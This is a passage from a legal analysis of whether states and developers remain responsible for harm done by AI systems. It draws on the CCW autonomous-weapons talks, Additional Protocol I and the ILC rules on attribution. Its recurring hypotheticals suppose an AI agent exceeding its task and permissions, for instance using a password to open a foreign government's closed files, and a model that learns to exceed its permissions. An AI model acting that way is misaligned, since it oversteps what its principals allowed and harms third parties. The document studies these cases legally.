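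In December 2024 the UN General Assembly affirmed in resolution 79/239 that international law applies throughout the life cycle of military AI. The Assembly's *Lethal autonomous weapons systems* (2025), a draft resolution that 21 states submitted that October, stresses the role of humans in the use of force "to ensure responsibility and accountability". The sponsors welcomed the expert group's rolling text and called on the CCW parties to complete it, so the draft is more an endorsement of the CCW talks than a separate source.

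| Text | Who remains responsible | Binding? | Private developers? | One state answering to another? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OECD AI principles, 2019, revised 2024 | AI actors, according to their roles | No | Yes | No |
| UNESCO Recommendation, 2021 | Natural persons or existing legal entities | No | Yes | No, though it mentions redress across borders |
| Political Declaration on military AI, 2023 | Humans in a chain of command | No | No | No |
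| General Assembly resolution 78/265, March 2024 | Nobody in particular | No | Indirectly, through states | No |
| Council of Europe convention, September 2024 | Those responsible for AI activities | On parties, once in force | Yes, by means each party chooses | No special rule; ordinary state responsibility for a breach |
| REAIM Blueprint, September 2024 | Humans | No | No direct duties | No |
| General Assembly resolution 79/239, December 2024 | Left to existing international law | No | No | No |
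| UN General Assembly draft on autonomous weapons, October 2025 | Humans, through their role in the use of force | No | No | No |

### Did these texts copy the CCW?

If civilian negotiators reached the non-transfer principle independently, the similar wording suggests that states hold this conviction about AI generally. But if everyone copied the CCW, the eight texts in the table may only repeat one idea.

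The civilian texts look more independent than the military ones, which mostly borrow from other texts. The Council of Europe convention's drafters listed the documents they had taken into account, among them the OECD principles, the UNESCO Recommendation, the EU's AI Act and the G7's guidelines for developers of advanced AI. The list includes no CCW text, but there was little reason to include one because the convention excludes defence. The list does show that the civilian texts draw on one another, and the convention also takes its definition of an AI system from the OECD.

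UNESCO is the uncertain case. *Legal personality & AI systems*, a short post on the Effective Altruism Forum, quotes the first draft of the Recommendation as saying that "responsibility should not be delegated to an AI system". That is strikingly close to the 2018 CCW wording, and the adopted text still warns against ceding life and death decisions to AI. The preamble names a long series of treaties and declarations without mentioning the CCW, however, and the sentence on delegation did not survive into the final version. The drafters may have known the CCW principle, or they may have been worrying about companies that blame their software, which is how the author of the post understood them. (The author disliked the ban on personality, asking what a company is if not some sort of artificial agent.)

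### Is it customary law?

Customary international law requires general practice and acceptance as law, and the ICJ has been fairly demanding about both. In the *North Sea Continental Shelf* cases (1969), it looked for extensive and virtually uniform practice, including by states whose interests the rule specially affects. For a rule about private AI developers, the United States would surely be one of those states. In its 1996 opinion on nuclear weapons, the court accepted that General Assembly resolutions can be evidence of what states regard as law, depending on their content and the conditions of their adoption.

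Whether the non-transfer principle is customary international law depends on how much it is taken to require. Nearly every state would agree that an AI system cannot bear international responsibility, and none appears to act otherwise. A court could recognize that much as custom with little risk, but the finding would add very little because international law already limits responsibility to those who can owe international obligations.

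A more useful rule would require every state to ensure that its law can trace AI harm to some person or institution. The UNESCO text supports this rule almost word for word. The Council of Europe's explanatory report presents the convention as a way to carry out existing human rights obligations rather than create new ones, so a supporter could infer that states already owe this duty.

The inference is weak, though. Governments that believed they already had a legal duty to keep AI harm traceable would have had little reason to make the UNESCO provisions voluntary. The domestic practice is also ambiguous. The US court that refused to recognise an AI inventor was interpreting the Patent Act, and nothing suggests that legislators in Idaho and Utah thought international law required their statutes. In 2017 the European Parliament asked the European Commission to consider a special status of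 "electronic persons" for the most sophisticated robots. Many people objected, but mainly because they thought it was a bad idea, not because they thought it would break international law.

A rule that a home state answers to other states for what its companies' AI does would help the government in the portal case. None of the texts contains this rule, and several governments resisted even the narrower prevention paragraph in the CCW draft. At the REAIM summit in A Coruña in February 2026, the United States and China declined to endorse an outcome document that affirmed human responsibility for AI-powered weapons. A rule of customary international law on civilian AI would be surprising when two of the states it would affect most are unwilling to endorse a non-binding text on military AI.

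### Is it a general principle of law?

Besides custom, international courts may apply another unwritten source, general principles of law. They usually find these by looking for rules common to the world's main legal systems and asking whether those rules suit relations between states. This route is more promising than custom for the broad view, because domestic courts have long dealt with harm caused by things that aren't persons. Alexander and colleagues explain that in modern law, the effects of an object normally trace back to some subject, such as its owner or manufacturer.

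They also mention that otherwise the law treats the event as an "act of god" and no one pays. Domestic systems therefore agree that things cannot be defendants, but they share no rule that somebody must always answer. When somebody does answer, it is typically the person who made, owned or used the thing. Applying that rule internationally would give the victim a claim against the developer. Making the developer's home state answer as an owner does would require a separate argument, and states rejected the simplest version of that argument when they declined to answer for everyone who holds their nationality.

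Druzin, Boute and Ramsden (2025) make a fuller argument of this kind in *Confronting Catastrophic Risk*. They argue that the precautionary principle, under which scientific uncertainty is no excuse for postponing measures against serious harm, is a general principle of international law and that, combined with the right to life, it would oblige states to regulate AI that might cause human extinction. The precautionary principle at least requires governments to act, and it has a long history in environmental law, though Druzin and colleagues acknowledge that its exact legal contours remain disputed. The non-transfer principle is much newer and doesn't specify what measures governments should take. Their argument also wouldn't cover most AI incidents, such as the opening of files on a government website, because these don't threaten humanity.

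The civilian texts also have a more modest use that does not depend on custom or a new general principle. *Council of Europe Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence* (2025), an article published by Cambridge University Press, argues that the convention's principles, including accountability, can guide the interpretation of existing human rights standards. For instance, a court could find that a state violates someone's right to a remedy if its law lets a company blame the model. This would give the principle real effect well outside weapons. But the claimant would normally be a person within that state's jurisdiction. A foreign government whose files an agent has opened would still need an obligation that the home state owed to it.

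## Second view: the principle belongs to weapons and armed conflict

A sceptic can accept that no machine will ever pay damages and still deny that the non-transfer principle helps a government after a foreign company's AI agent has opened the government's files. On this view, the principle works in war because the law of war already connects a weapon's effects to an officer and a state, but nothing outside war does the same for a company's AI agent.

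The wording supports this reading. In 2018 states wrote about responsibility for decisions on the use of weapons, not about the effects of machines in general. The December 2025 rolling text of the GGE on LAWS adds that IHL imposes obligations on states, parties to armed conflict and individuals, and not on machines. All three groups already had duties under IHL, so there are still many who could be held responsible once machines are ruled out.

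The text the group adopted in September 2026 was apparently narrower still. According to Human Rights Watch's *UN talks on killer robots ends with calls for negotiations growing* (2026), the final version dropped references to design and development and covered only IHL, while earlier drafts had covered all international law. Something about the earlier stages probably survived, because the chair told diplomats the following week that the report still had measures for various stages of a weapon's life cycle, according to the transcript in the United Nations' *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties*. But a text that no longer mentions design and development is a poor basis for a rule about companies that design and develop AI.

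### What war supplies

Much of the relevant law is in Additional Protocol I, a 1977 treaty that updated the Geneva Conventions for wars between states. Australia is a party. The United States signed the protocol but never ratified it, though older treaties and customary international law bind the country to some of the same rules.

| In war | What it does | Nearest civilian counterpart |
|---|---|---|
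| Armed forces that belong to the state | Makes soldiers' conduct the state's conduct | A company, which is separate from the state |
| Chain of command | Lets officers limit a weapon's mission and stop it | Managers at the developer, and customers whom they don't command |
| Legal review of new weapons | Checks a weapon against international law before use | Safety testing, often by the developer itself |
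| Criminal liability of commanders | Punishes superiors who fail to stop their subordinates' crimes | Offences for company officers in some fields, such as food safety |
| State responsibility for all acts of the armed forces | Gives the injured state a claim against the other state | An employer's liability for its staff, which falls on the company |

### Who stands in for the commander?

In a state's army, a commander decides where and how to use a weapon. When the weapon is autonomous, the rolling text provides that those responsible for its use should limit the types of target, the area, the duration and the number of attacks. The weapon should be unable to change its own mission significantly without human intervention, and it should have a means of timely deactivation or self-destruction.

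A commander therefore knows the operation, controls the weapon and has a legal duty to use that control properly. In civilian AI, different people have the knowledge and the control. A customer knows what task the agent is doing but not how the developer trained it. The manager who approves a release has seen the test results but can't know what a million customers will ask for. A firm that builds the model into its own product knows a little about how the model was developed and a little about how customers use it.

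The gap is smaller when the developer of an agent also runs it, for instance in an internal test. Somebody at the company chose the task, gave the agent its permissions and could have stopped it. That person looks a lot like a commander, except that they answer to an employer rather than the state.

### What replaces the weapons review?

*The development of new anti-personnel weapons* (2017) quotes Article 36 of Additional Protocol I, which requires a state that studies, develops, acquires or adopts a new weapon to determine whether international law would prohibit its use in some or all circumstances. The article also covers new means and methods of warfare, so it can apply to software. In its guide to these reviews, the International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC) argues that they are in every state's interest, including states that have not joined the protocol, because they help armed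 forces fight lawfully.

Article 36 doesn't prescribe a procedure, and each state judges its own weapons. Reed, citing Natalia Jevglevskaja on the article's "poor implementation", adds that most states have no review mechanism. This is a problem for the sceptic's argument, which assumes that such mechanisms exist in war.

Developers test their models before release, and some let outside bodies test them too. A careful company's tests may well be more thorough than a small army's weapons review, but they address a different legal question. A weapons reviewer compares a weapon's expected use with known prohibitions, such as the ban on inherently indiscriminate weapons. A general-purpose model has no single expected use, and no comparable set of international prohibitions exists for it. An agreed list of AI red lines would fill part of this gap by giving the reviewer prohibitions to check against.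 The reviewer would still have to predict how the model behaves in uses nobody has thought of yet.

### Command responsibility

Command responsibility makes superiors criminally liable for failing to stop their subordinates' crimes. Additional Protocol I addresses it in Articles 86 ("Failure to act") and 87 ("Duty of commanders"). A superior is not excused for a subordinate's breach if he knew, or should have concluded from the information he had, that it was happening or about to happen, and did not take all feasible measures to prevent or repress it.

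Even in war, command responsibility fits machines badly. As Docherty points out, a commander may be unable to foresee what a robot will do. The rule also concerns breaches by subordinates, and a weapon is not a subordinate who can commit one. If an autonomous weapon kills civilians although everyone involved behaved reasonably, there may be no crime that the commander failed to prevent. The rule is useful when soldiers misuse the weapon. It isn't needed when a commander launches the weapon knowing that it will hit civilians, because the commander is directly liable for the launch.

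The Rome Statute, the treaty behind the International Criminal Court, extends a version of the rule to civilian superiors, who could include company directors. But it covers only the gravest crimes, such as genocide and war crimes, so it would not apply to opening a government's files. Domestic law goes further in some fields. Reed mentions managers whom the law holds liable for workplace accidents because they didn't reasonably ensure compliance with safety codes. In *United States v. Park* (1975), the US Supreme Court upheld the conviction of a supermarket chain's president over rats in a warehouse because he had the authority to deal with them, even though he hadn't caused the problem. Legislators could write a comparable offence for the executives of AI developers, who often have more control over their models than Park had over the infestation.

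### Responsibility for all acts of the armed forces

Article 91 matters most to an injured state. It makes a party to a conflict responsible for "all acts committed by persons forming part of its armed forces", as quoted in the ICRC's *Additional Protocol I to the Geneva Conventions of 1949 (Article 91)*. The United States accepted nearly the same words in the 1907 Hague Convention on land warfare. The ICRC casebook on the law of war describes this as strict responsibility, and as one of the points where international humanitarian law changes the general rules on state responsibility.

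A state owes compensation under Article 91 only if it has violated the Geneva Conventions or the protocol, and only "if the case demands", so this is still not absolute liability. But the injured state doesn't have to identify which soldier was at fault, or show that the soldier's government wanted the result. The traditional system suits a government bringing a claim on its own behalf, but according to the casebook, it doesn't give individual victims a right to compensation.

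An employer's liability for its staff has a similar structure. A company generally pays for harm that its employees do in the course of their work, even if it told them not to. Courts could extend this rule to AI agents fairly easily, but the company would be the one to pay, and Article 91 would not shift that liability to its home state. IHL comes closest to covering private business through contracts. According to the ICRC's casebook, a state's duty to ensure respect for the Geneva Conventions can extend to private military and security companies acting on its behalf. That might include a developer working for an army, but not one selling subscriptions to accountants.

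### Whose decision is a training run?

The principle keeps people responsible for decisions, and in war a decision to use a weapon usually has a place, a time and some kind of target. A training run is different because, although executives decide to pay for it and researchers choose the data and the rewards, nobody chooses the resulting behaviour in detail. The later decision to release the model is more like putting a product on the market than ordering an attack, since the people who decide don't know which tasks the model will be given.

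Training and release are both human decisions, often well-documented ones, and a court can ask whether they were reasonable. The sceptic would therefore go too far in claiming that no human decided anything. But a company made those decisions, which is a problem for the injured government. If the home state doesn't require developers to get permission, no official has approved or refused the release. A state responsible only for its own decisions then has little to answer for, unless its failure to regulate counts.

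### What states consented to

The sceptic also argues that states are mostly bound by rules they have accepted, and that they accepted these words in a treaty with a limited scope. The original Article 1 of the CCW applies the convention to the situations covered by common Article 2 of the Geneva Conventions (wars and other armed conflicts between states, and occupation) and to the wars of national liberation covered by Additional Protocol I. A 2001 amendment extended the CCW to civil wars for the states that accept it, but neither version covers a company's software in peacetime.

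The guiding principles contain a safeguard for civilian technology. United Nations (2022), a working paper for the expert group, repeats the principle that what states decide in these talks should not slow progress in peaceful uses of autonomous technology or limit access to them. It also repeats that the CCW is an appropriate framework for autonomous weapons in the context of the convention's objectives and purposes. In September 2026, according to the UN transcript, Türkiye's delegate said that nothing in the report affects legitimate research, development and industrial activities, or requires states to share source code or training data. A government that wants this on record in talks about weapons would not expect to have accepted a rule for chatbots.

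Even the states that want much more from the talks are asking for it within the subject of autonomous weapons. Anews' *UN sees progress on autonomous weapons regulation* (2026) reports that the ICRC counted 163 states in support of an October 2026 resolution in a UN General Assembly committee, which called for negotiations on an autonomous weapons instrument.

The consent argument shows that the CCW principle is not the source of a duty to regulate AI companies. But a state may still owe that duty under another treaty or under custom, and the limits of the CCW would then be no defence. The safeguard for peaceful uses is also weaker than it looks, because it protects progress and access, and making a company pay for the damage it causes needn't prevent either.

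### Is war so different?

One reply to the sceptic is to question how well the wartime institutions work. This is more effective than pointing out that a machine can't answer for anything in peacetime either, because the sceptic can grant that and ask which institution is supposed to act on it. Reed thinks that individual, legal and political accountability for autonomous weapons all fail in places. She proposes "imputed accountability", under which a person or institution can answer for acts they did not commit. Robert in den Bosch, the chair of the Geneva talks, told Reuters that some states want new rules to close supposed accountability gaps in IHL, while Russia and the United States think existing law is enough (Le Poidevin, 2026, *Progress on rules for lethal autonomous weapons urgently needed*). If states keep the principle in war despite these weaknesses, similar weaknesses in peacetime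 are not a decisive reason to abandon it there.

Peacetime law can also be stricter than the law of war. In war, a soldier may generally shoot an enemy fighter who poses no immediate threat, whereas a police officer may use force only when absolutely necessary and as a last resort. For this reason, the ICRC's *Working paper submitted to the CCW Group of Governmental Experts* (2026) argues that police use of autonomous weapons against people would likely be incompatible with human rights law. It would be odd if states had to keep humans responsible for machines in war, where the law permits more killing, but not in peacetime.

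In Human Rights Watch's *Convention on Conventional Weapons Group of Governmental Experts* (2026), Docherty urged delegations to keep a reference to applicable international law because it would include human rights law. If the final text covers only IHL, she lost that argument, but human rights law still applies. However, states owe human rights duties mainly to people within their jurisdiction, and the police example concerns a state's own officers. People whose records a foreign agent opens may find it easier to complain about their own government's security than about another state's failure to regulate. A government complaining about its own files does not hold human rights.

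### The same model for soldiers and civilians

The sceptic also needs a boundary between military and civilian AI, and developers now sell to both sides of it. Anthropic sells its Claude models to ordinary businesses, and US Central Command reportedly used Claude during the 2026 air strikes on Iran for intelligence work that included identifying targets and simulating combat. Outlook Business' *US Military Was Using Anthropic Models as It Bombed Iran* (2026) takes this from *The Wall Street Journal*, which cited sources, so the details are less certain than the fact of military use. Anthropic says it permits defence use except for mass domestic surveillance of Americans and fully autonomous weapons. It refused a Pentagon demand to allow every lawful military purpose, and a few hours before the strikes President Trump ordered federal agencies to stop using its technology.

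Anthropic isn't unusual in this. *AI Giants Work Hand-in-Hand With the Pentagon, Contracts Reveal* (Biddle, 2026) reports on records about military work with OpenAI, Google and xAI as well as Anthropic. The Intercept sued to obtain the records.

A sceptic can reply that the law of war applies to how a product is used, not to the product itself. The same truck can carry soldiers one day and vegetables the next, and the law of war doesn't cover the vegetable delivery. This is a good answer in most cases. Central Command is responsible for how it picks targets, whatever software it uses, and a shop's use of the same model for invoices is outside the law of war.

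The answer works less well when the harm comes from something that both uses share. Suppose a model learns in training to exceed its permissions. For one customer it adds the wrong building to a list of targets, and for another it opens a foreign ministry's files. Both harms come from the same mistake by the same engineers. The state that was attacked can hold the attacking state responsible if the attack broke IHL, but the state whose files were opened may have no claim against any state. The sceptic can reply that this difference follows from what states have agreed, but it is still hard to justify.

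A strict reading of the principle also excludes much of the military use. If Claude suggests a target and an officer decides whether to strike it, a human has intervened, so the system does not meet the rolling text's working description of a lethal autonomous weapon. A sceptic who applies the principle only to such weapons has to rely on ordinary IHL for the Iran example too.

### What a treaty or a licence could rebuild

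The weapons review would be the easiest support to recreate. A state could refuse to let a developer release a powerful model, or run one internally with internet access, until a public authority had tested it against agreed red lines. A treaty could require every party to do this and, unlike Article 36, to let outsiders check the results. The licence to release or run the model would also be an official decision, which answers the complaint that the state never decided anything. After an accident, an injured government could ask whether officials had issued the licence in breach of the treaty, though the licence wouldn't make the state responsible for every accident.

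The commander is harder to replace, but the law could require each developer to name a senior person with the power to stop a release or shut down an agent. European aviation law already requires airlines to have an "accountable manager" with a comparable role. A treaty could also oblige states to make serious neglect by the named person a crime, much as the OECD's 1997 convention obliges its parties to criminalise the bribery of foreign officials. This would work well for a developer's own agents but less well for customers' agents, because no executive can supervise what millions of people ask a model to do.

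Licensing cannot make a developer part of the state in the way an army is. A licensed airline is still a private airline, and a government can't give its officials a general's authority over AI companies' staff without nationalising the companies. A licence also wouldn't make the state responsible for everything a developer does, because Article 91 imposes that responsibility only for a state's own armed forces. States could accept the same responsibility for their AI companies by treaty, but that would be a new obligation.

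## Third view: developers' conduct can be attributed to states

On the third view, the existing rules on attribution sometimes treat a developer's conduct as that of its home state, in which case an injured government doesn't need a new treaty. The ILC Articles set out several ways in which people outside a government can act for it, and a developer that works closely with officials may fit one of them. Lawyers already apply these rules to cyber operations, as in *The Attribution of Cyber Operations to States in International Law* (2025), an expert report from the Geneva Centre for Security Policy (GCSP) that begins with state organs.

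Arguments about attribution and AI often merge two questions. The first is whether what an AI system does counts as the conduct of whoever runs it. The second is whether that person's or company's conduct counts as the state's. A soldier who runs the system plainly acts for the state, so lawyers who write about weapons have mostly argued about the first question. A private developer's link to the state is usually harder to prove, and the main routes to attribution in the ILC Articles all concern that link.

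### State organs and bodies with public powers

Under Article 4, the conduct of any state organ is an act of the state, whatever the organ's function and however junior it is. The rule covers any person or body that is an organ under the state's own law, including a military cyber unit or a government research laboratory. If a tax inspector starts an AI agent at work and it enters foreign computers, the inspector's conduct is the state's even if no minister knew.

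Companies normally fall outside Article 4, even when a state owns them. The International Law Commission's commentary treats a company as separate from its shareholders unless it is a mere device for fraud or evasion. The ICJ also accepts that, in exceptional cases, a group with no official status can be treated as a state organ because it depends so completely on the state that it is really the state's instrument. A developer with private investors and millions of customers falls far short of that test, but a front company that an intelligence service sets up, funds and staffs might meet it.

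Article 5 is more promising for claims about contractors. Viñuales and Hailes (2026) explain in *Article 5* that the rule covers a body that is not a state organ but that the state's law empowers "to exercise elements of the governmental authority", provided the body is acting in that capacity at the time. Maddocks, in the *Virginia Journal of International Law*, reads the commentary as aimed at private entities that exercise governmental authority in place of state organs. The Commission's examples include private prison guards and airlines that carry out immigration checks. Another is a railway company with police powers, whose conduct is attributed to the state when it uses those powers but not when it sells tickets.

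Training a language model is not an exercise of governmental authority, and a licence to train powerful models would not bring the developer under Article 5, because the Commission doesn't count permission under general regulation as governmental authority. A company would probably fall under Article 5 if a statute gave it the power to decide visa applications and its AI system decided them, because deciding visa applications is an exercise of governmental authority.

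### Instructions, direction or control

Article 8 covers people with no public powers. Under the International Law Commission's rule, their conduct is attributed to a state if they act on its instructions or under its direction or control. Instructions are the simpler case, as when a government recruits private hackers and tells them which ministry to break into. Direction and control are harder, and two international courts have disagreed about how much control a state must have.

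The leading case is *Nicaragua v. United States* (1986). In the 1980s the United States supported the contras, a rebel force fighting the Nicaraguan government, and Nicaragua argued that the contras' crimes were therefore American acts. The ICJ disagreed. *Democratic Accountability for Autonomous Systems* (Malik, Nayak and colleagues, 2026) explains that even financing, organising and equipping the group, selecting its targets and planning an operation as a whole were not enough. Nicaragua would have had to prove that the United States had "effective control" of the operations in which the contras committed the crimes. The court still held the United States responsible for what its own agencies had done, including arming the contras and laying mines in Nicaraguan waters.

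The UN criminal court for the former Yugoslavia took a looser approach in *Tadić* (1999). Duško Tadić was a Bosnian Serb accused of crimes against Bosnian Muslims. Some of the charges depended on the war being international, and so on whether the Bosnian Serb forces were acting for Yugoslavia. The appeals chamber thought effective control too strict a test for an organised, hierarchical group. It required only that the state have "overall control", meaning that the state helped to organise, coordinate or plan the group's military activity, besides financing, training or equipping it. The state didn't need to have ordered the particular crime. For individuals and loosely organised groups, the chamber still required specific instructions from the state or its later public approval.

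The ICJ returned to the question in the *Bosnian Genocide* case (2007). In July 1995 Bosnian Serb forces killed more than 7,000 Bosnian Muslim men and boys from Srebrenica. Serbia had given those forces money and other support. The court found that the killings were genocide but did not attribute them to Serbia, because the evidence did not show that Serbian authorities had instructed the killers or had effective control of the operation. (It did find that Serbia had failed in its own duty to prevent genocide.) The court said that a state must have control over each operation in which the violations occurred, and that a test of overall control stretched the connection between a state and its responsibility almost to breaking point.

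Bosnia had also argued that the special nature of genocide justified a different test. The court replied that the rules on attribution do not vary with the nature of the wrongful act unless states have clearly agreed on a special rule. The seriousness of crossing an AI red line would therefore not by itself make attribution easier. The test of control would be the same for a company's self-replicating model as for its opening of a few files, even though the model could do far more damage.

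*Tadić* still has supporters. The ILC's commentary distinguishes it as a case about individual guilt and the classification of a war, and leaves the degree of control to be judged case by case. Some accounts make the commentary sound more one-sided than it is. Nayak, Malik and colleagues (2026), for example, write in *Autonomous Cyber Weapons as AI-Enabled Digital Harms* that it adopts effective control. Even so, since the 2007 judgment, a government suing at the ICJ would be unwise to rely on overall control.

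### Conduct that a state adopts

Under Article 11, a state can become responsible for private conduct by acknowledging it and adopting it as its own. The rule comes largely from the *Tehran Hostages* case (1980). On 4 November 1979, militants seized the US embassy in Tehran and took hostages. The ICJ did not attribute the initial attack to Iran, because nobody had shown that the militants were acting for the state, and Iranian leaders' congratulations afterwards did not change that. But on 17 November, Ayatollah Khomeini decreed that the embassy and the hostages would stay as they were until the United States handed over the former Shah and his property. That approval and the decision to prolong the situation made the continuing occupation Iran's own act.

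A president who calls a company's intrusion clever has therefore endorsed it but hasn't adopted it, and a government that merely declines to prosecute hasn't adopted it either. The state would adopt the intrusion if officials took the stolen files, announced that the state would keep them, and told the company to leave its agent inside the foreign network. From then on, the company would be acting on the state's instructions, so Article 8 would apply as well.

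### When an agent exceeds its task

Under Article 7, a state answers for its organs, and for bodies with governmental authority, even when they exceed their authority or ignore instructions, provided they act in their official capacity. This largely removes a defence that governments often use, that the person who did the harm was disobeying orders. In the *Caire* case, Mexican officers demanded money from a French citizen and shot him when he didn't produce it. In 1929, a claims commission held Mexico responsible because the men had acted as officers and used the means their position gave them. The commission would have excluded responsibility only if the killing had been a purely private act.

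An AI agent that exceeds its task looks very similar. Suppose a ministry gives an agent a password, a budget and the task of collecting published trade figures, and the agent uses the password to open closed files. The ministry chose the agent and gave it the means, much as Mexico chose its officers and gave them guns. If a state can't avoid responsibility by arguing that its officers disobeyed, it is hard to see why it could by arguing that its AI agent did.

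Article 7, however, covers people and bodies that are already acting for the state under other rules, and no rule gives software that status. Rohit Gupta points out in *Who Let the Bots Out* (Verfassungsblog, 2024) that Article 7 covers the commander who approved the system's use, not the system. So if an official runs an agent without the permission that the ministry's rules require, Article 7 attributes the official's unauthorised act to the state. It does not settle whether the official is also responsible for everything the agent then does.

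Article 7 also doesn't apply to people who act for a state only under Article 8, such as a company with a contract but no public powers. According to the Commission's commentary, a state that gives such people lawful instructions does not generally take the risk that they will carry them out unlawfully. But if the state has effective control of the operation, their conduct is still attributable to it even if they ignored a particular instruction. A state can therefore be responsible when a tax inspector's AI agent exceeds its task, even where only the company would be responsible if a contractor's agent did the same.

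### Is the system's output anyone's conduct?

A state is an abstraction and, as Milanovic (2020) puts it, can act only through human beings. Boutin starts from this premise in *State responsibility in relation to military applications of artificial intelligence*. If attribution requires human conduct, a lawyer has to find the human conduct behind what the machine did, and Boutin does this for four kinds of military system.

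With a vision aid, the operator can see the target too, so the operator's own acts are the relevant conduct. An air defence system in automatic mode fires faster than its operator can sensibly intervene, so the relevant conduct is that of the people who decided to deploy it and set its limits. The answer is less clear for systems that recommend targets. An officer formally approves each strike, but may have no real ability to check a recommendation based on more data than a person can read. Depending on how much control the officer had, the relevant conduct is either the approval or the earlier decision to adopt the system. Her last case is a future system so independent that its link to any human decision may be too weak for attribution.

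The air defence system is the closest comparison for most civilian AI agents. Somebody gives the agent a task and permissions, and it then works for an hour or a day with nobody watching each step. On Boutin's approach, the relevant conduct is the decision to launch the agent with those permissions, and perhaps the developer's earlier decisions about what to train and release. She is probably right that people can always trace the system's behaviour back to some human choice, but it is less certain that the choice will have broken a rule.

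Pacholska (2022), in *Military Artificial Intelligence and the Principle of Distinction*, uses an example to show why this matters. An army guards its base with a weapon that detects approaching attackers. One night, villagers fleeing from rebels come towards the base carrying machetes for protection, don't respond to warnings, and look like a threat. Pacholska gives two versions of what happens next, and civilians die in both. In one, the commander asks human sentries to check, they confirm the hostile intent, and the commander approves the attack. In the other, a fully autonomous weapon fires by itself.

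Pacholska attributes the commander's conduct to the state in both versions, since officers are state organs. But in the first, she thinks there may be no breach, because the commander took every feasible precaution and made an honest and reasonable mistake. In the second, the breach is deploying a weapon that fires without anyone verifying the target. The state's responsibility therefore depends on what the law required of the commander. The amount of AI involved matters only because it affected whether anyone checked the target.

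Gupta objects to Boutin's reliance on causation, which he considers irrelevant to attribution. Pacholska also says that attribution doesn't require proof of a causal link between the commander's act and the harm. The commentary partly supports them, because it bases attribution on legal criteria rather than on a mere factual link. But I don't think the disagreement matters much, since Boutin and Pacholska both arrive at the decision to deploy. Causation also still matters when the injured state claims compensation, because a state owes reparation only for injury that its wrongful act caused.

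Gupta also says, incorrectly, that Boutin absolves the state where the system is fully autonomous. Boutin suggests that a lawyer could attribute such a system's conduct directly to the state, and concludes that there is no responsibility gap as far as states are concerned.

### The proposal to treat machines as state agents

If a weapon's conduct were attributed directly to the state, no one would need to look for a human decision behind it. Pacholska proposes this for fully autonomous weapons, which she defines as future systems that can change their own rules of operation beyond a set framework. She would treat such a weapon as an agent of the state that fields it and apply the rules for state organs. She thinks it unfair for the state's responsibility to depend on finding a commander at fault. The commander might face a military court even though the weapon had passed its legal review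 and then malfunctioned in the kind of situation the army had tested it for.

Pacholska's legal basis is a broad definition of "agent" from a 1949 ICJ opinion, which covered any person through whom the United Nations acts. She thinks the definition could extend to objects, and that Article 4 could be read as covering "organs or agents". She acknowledges that this is a proposal for what the law should be and that no state has used it. Jaemin Lee, whom Gupta discusses, similarly suggests that an AI system could count as an "organ" or "entity" if a state delegates authority to it. Gupta replies that the ILC Articles are written with human beings in mind throughout, and that supporters still need a legal basis for extending them beyond humans.

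Boutin considers a different version, in which an advanced system acts under the state's instructions or control in the sense of Article 8. She dislikes it because it encourages people to think of the machine as a moral agent or legal person. She also suggests that Article 7 could then help with disobedient systems, but Article 7 doesn't cover people acting under Article 8. Pacholska's version avoids this problem by using Article 4.

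Boutin's worry about personhood seems overstated. In many countries an animal's owner pays for the harm it does, and nobody concludes that the animal has legal duties. Direct attribution would also fit the non-transfer principle quite well, since the state, not the machine, would be responsible for what the machine does. The proposal's legal basis is weaker. The 1949 opinion refers to a *person* through whom an organisation acts, and even a generous reading of that word would not include a gun turret.

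Some lawyers would say that none of this is necessary. Nayak and colleagues argue that when a military cyber command fields an autonomous system, Article 4 makes the conduct attributable to the state whether a human or a machine performed the individual act. They still propose treaty language to remove any doubt. Under their text, a state that authorises an autonomous cyber weapon is responsible for what the weapon does within its authorised limits. The state could avoid responsibility by proving both that the system had scored well enough on their measure of human control and that the harm came from an action outside its programmed limits. This exception is a little odd, because Article 7 does not excuse a state when a soldier exceeds their authority.

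If adopted, any of these proposals would apply only to machines that states field. If a company's AI agent caused harm, the injured government would still have to show that the company's conduct is attributable to a state.

### One developer in three situations

Suppose that a developer's agent opens closed files belonging to a neighbouring country's tax authority, and that the developer's home state would breach an international obligation if it did the same. Between versions of this case, only the developer's relationship with its home government changes.

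**Running the agent for a ministry.** The trade ministry has hired the developer to collect foreign customs data. If ministry staff run the agent themselves, Article 4 applies to their conduct. If the ministry tells the developer to get the closed files, Article 8 applies because the developer is acting on the ministry's instructions. If a statute has given the developer power to conduct customs investigations and the agent opens the files during one, Article 5 attributes the developer's conduct to the state. Under Article 7, the state cannot avoid this by arguing that the developer exceeded its powers.

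In the hardest case, which is probably also the most common, the ministry asks only for published figures, and the company's agent goes further without anyone telling it to. Because the instruction was lawful and the company has no public powers, its conduct is attributable to the state only if officials effectively controlled the operation, for instance by choosing the servers, setting the agent's permissions and deciding whether each run went ahead. A contract that only describes the final report is not enough.

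The ministry's purchase of the system is its own act in any event. Boutin argues that a state buying military AI has to test it and ask the supplier how it works, and that wilful blindness is no excuse. The argument should also apply to a trade ministry if the purchase could breach one of the state's obligations. She also cites a proposal by Kate Crawford and Jason Schultz to treat companies that supply AI for government decisions as state actors under US constitutional doctrine. That could help Americans sue such companies, but a domestic doctrine doesn't change the test in the ILC Articles.

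Proof would also be hard to obtain, because the contract, the instructions and the agent's logs would all be in the other country. Finding out whose software did something is easier than finding out who told whom to run it. Malik and colleagues note that experts have strong technical evidence about the origin of Stuxnet, the malware that damaged Iranian nuclear centrifuges, but that no public record shows who authorised it.

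**Training the model with public funding and oversight.** The government pays for part of the training, lends the company computing power and has officials check safety tests before release. A customer later runs the finished agent, and it opens the files. The United States did more than this for the contras, and that was not enough for attribution. The officials had no control over the customer's run, the operation in which the agent opened the files.

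Showing that officials directed the training would not necessarily help either. If they told the company to make the model good at breaking into computers, the training might be attributable to the state, but the later intrusion would still be a separate event, started by a customer whom no official had met. The injured government would have to find a rule that the training itself broke.

The overall control test might produce a different result. A company is organised and hierarchical, and a government that funds it and helps to plan its work is doing roughly what *Tadić* requires. But the chamber was thinking of armed groups, and reviewing a company's safety tests falls short of planning its activities. A joint programme in which officials and executives decide what the agents will do abroad would be a stronger case for attribution.

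**Acting alone.** The developer has no government contract or funding, and its own staff set the agent running, so Articles 4, 5 and 8 don't apply. Article 11 would apply only if a government adopted the intrusion as its own, which is unlikely. Incorporation in a country doesn't make the company's conduct attributable to that state, so a claim against the home state would have to rest on the state's own failure to prevent the harm.

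### How far this reaches, and whether it discourages supervision

This route covers much of what governments do with AI, even when a private company made the model, but little private AI development. Most developers train models on their own initiative and sell them to customers whom no government directs, so a claimant will usually find no stronger link to a state than funding, regulation and friendly relations with ministers. The voluntary White House accord of September 2026 would hardly change this, since a company's promise to control itself does not put it under the state's control.

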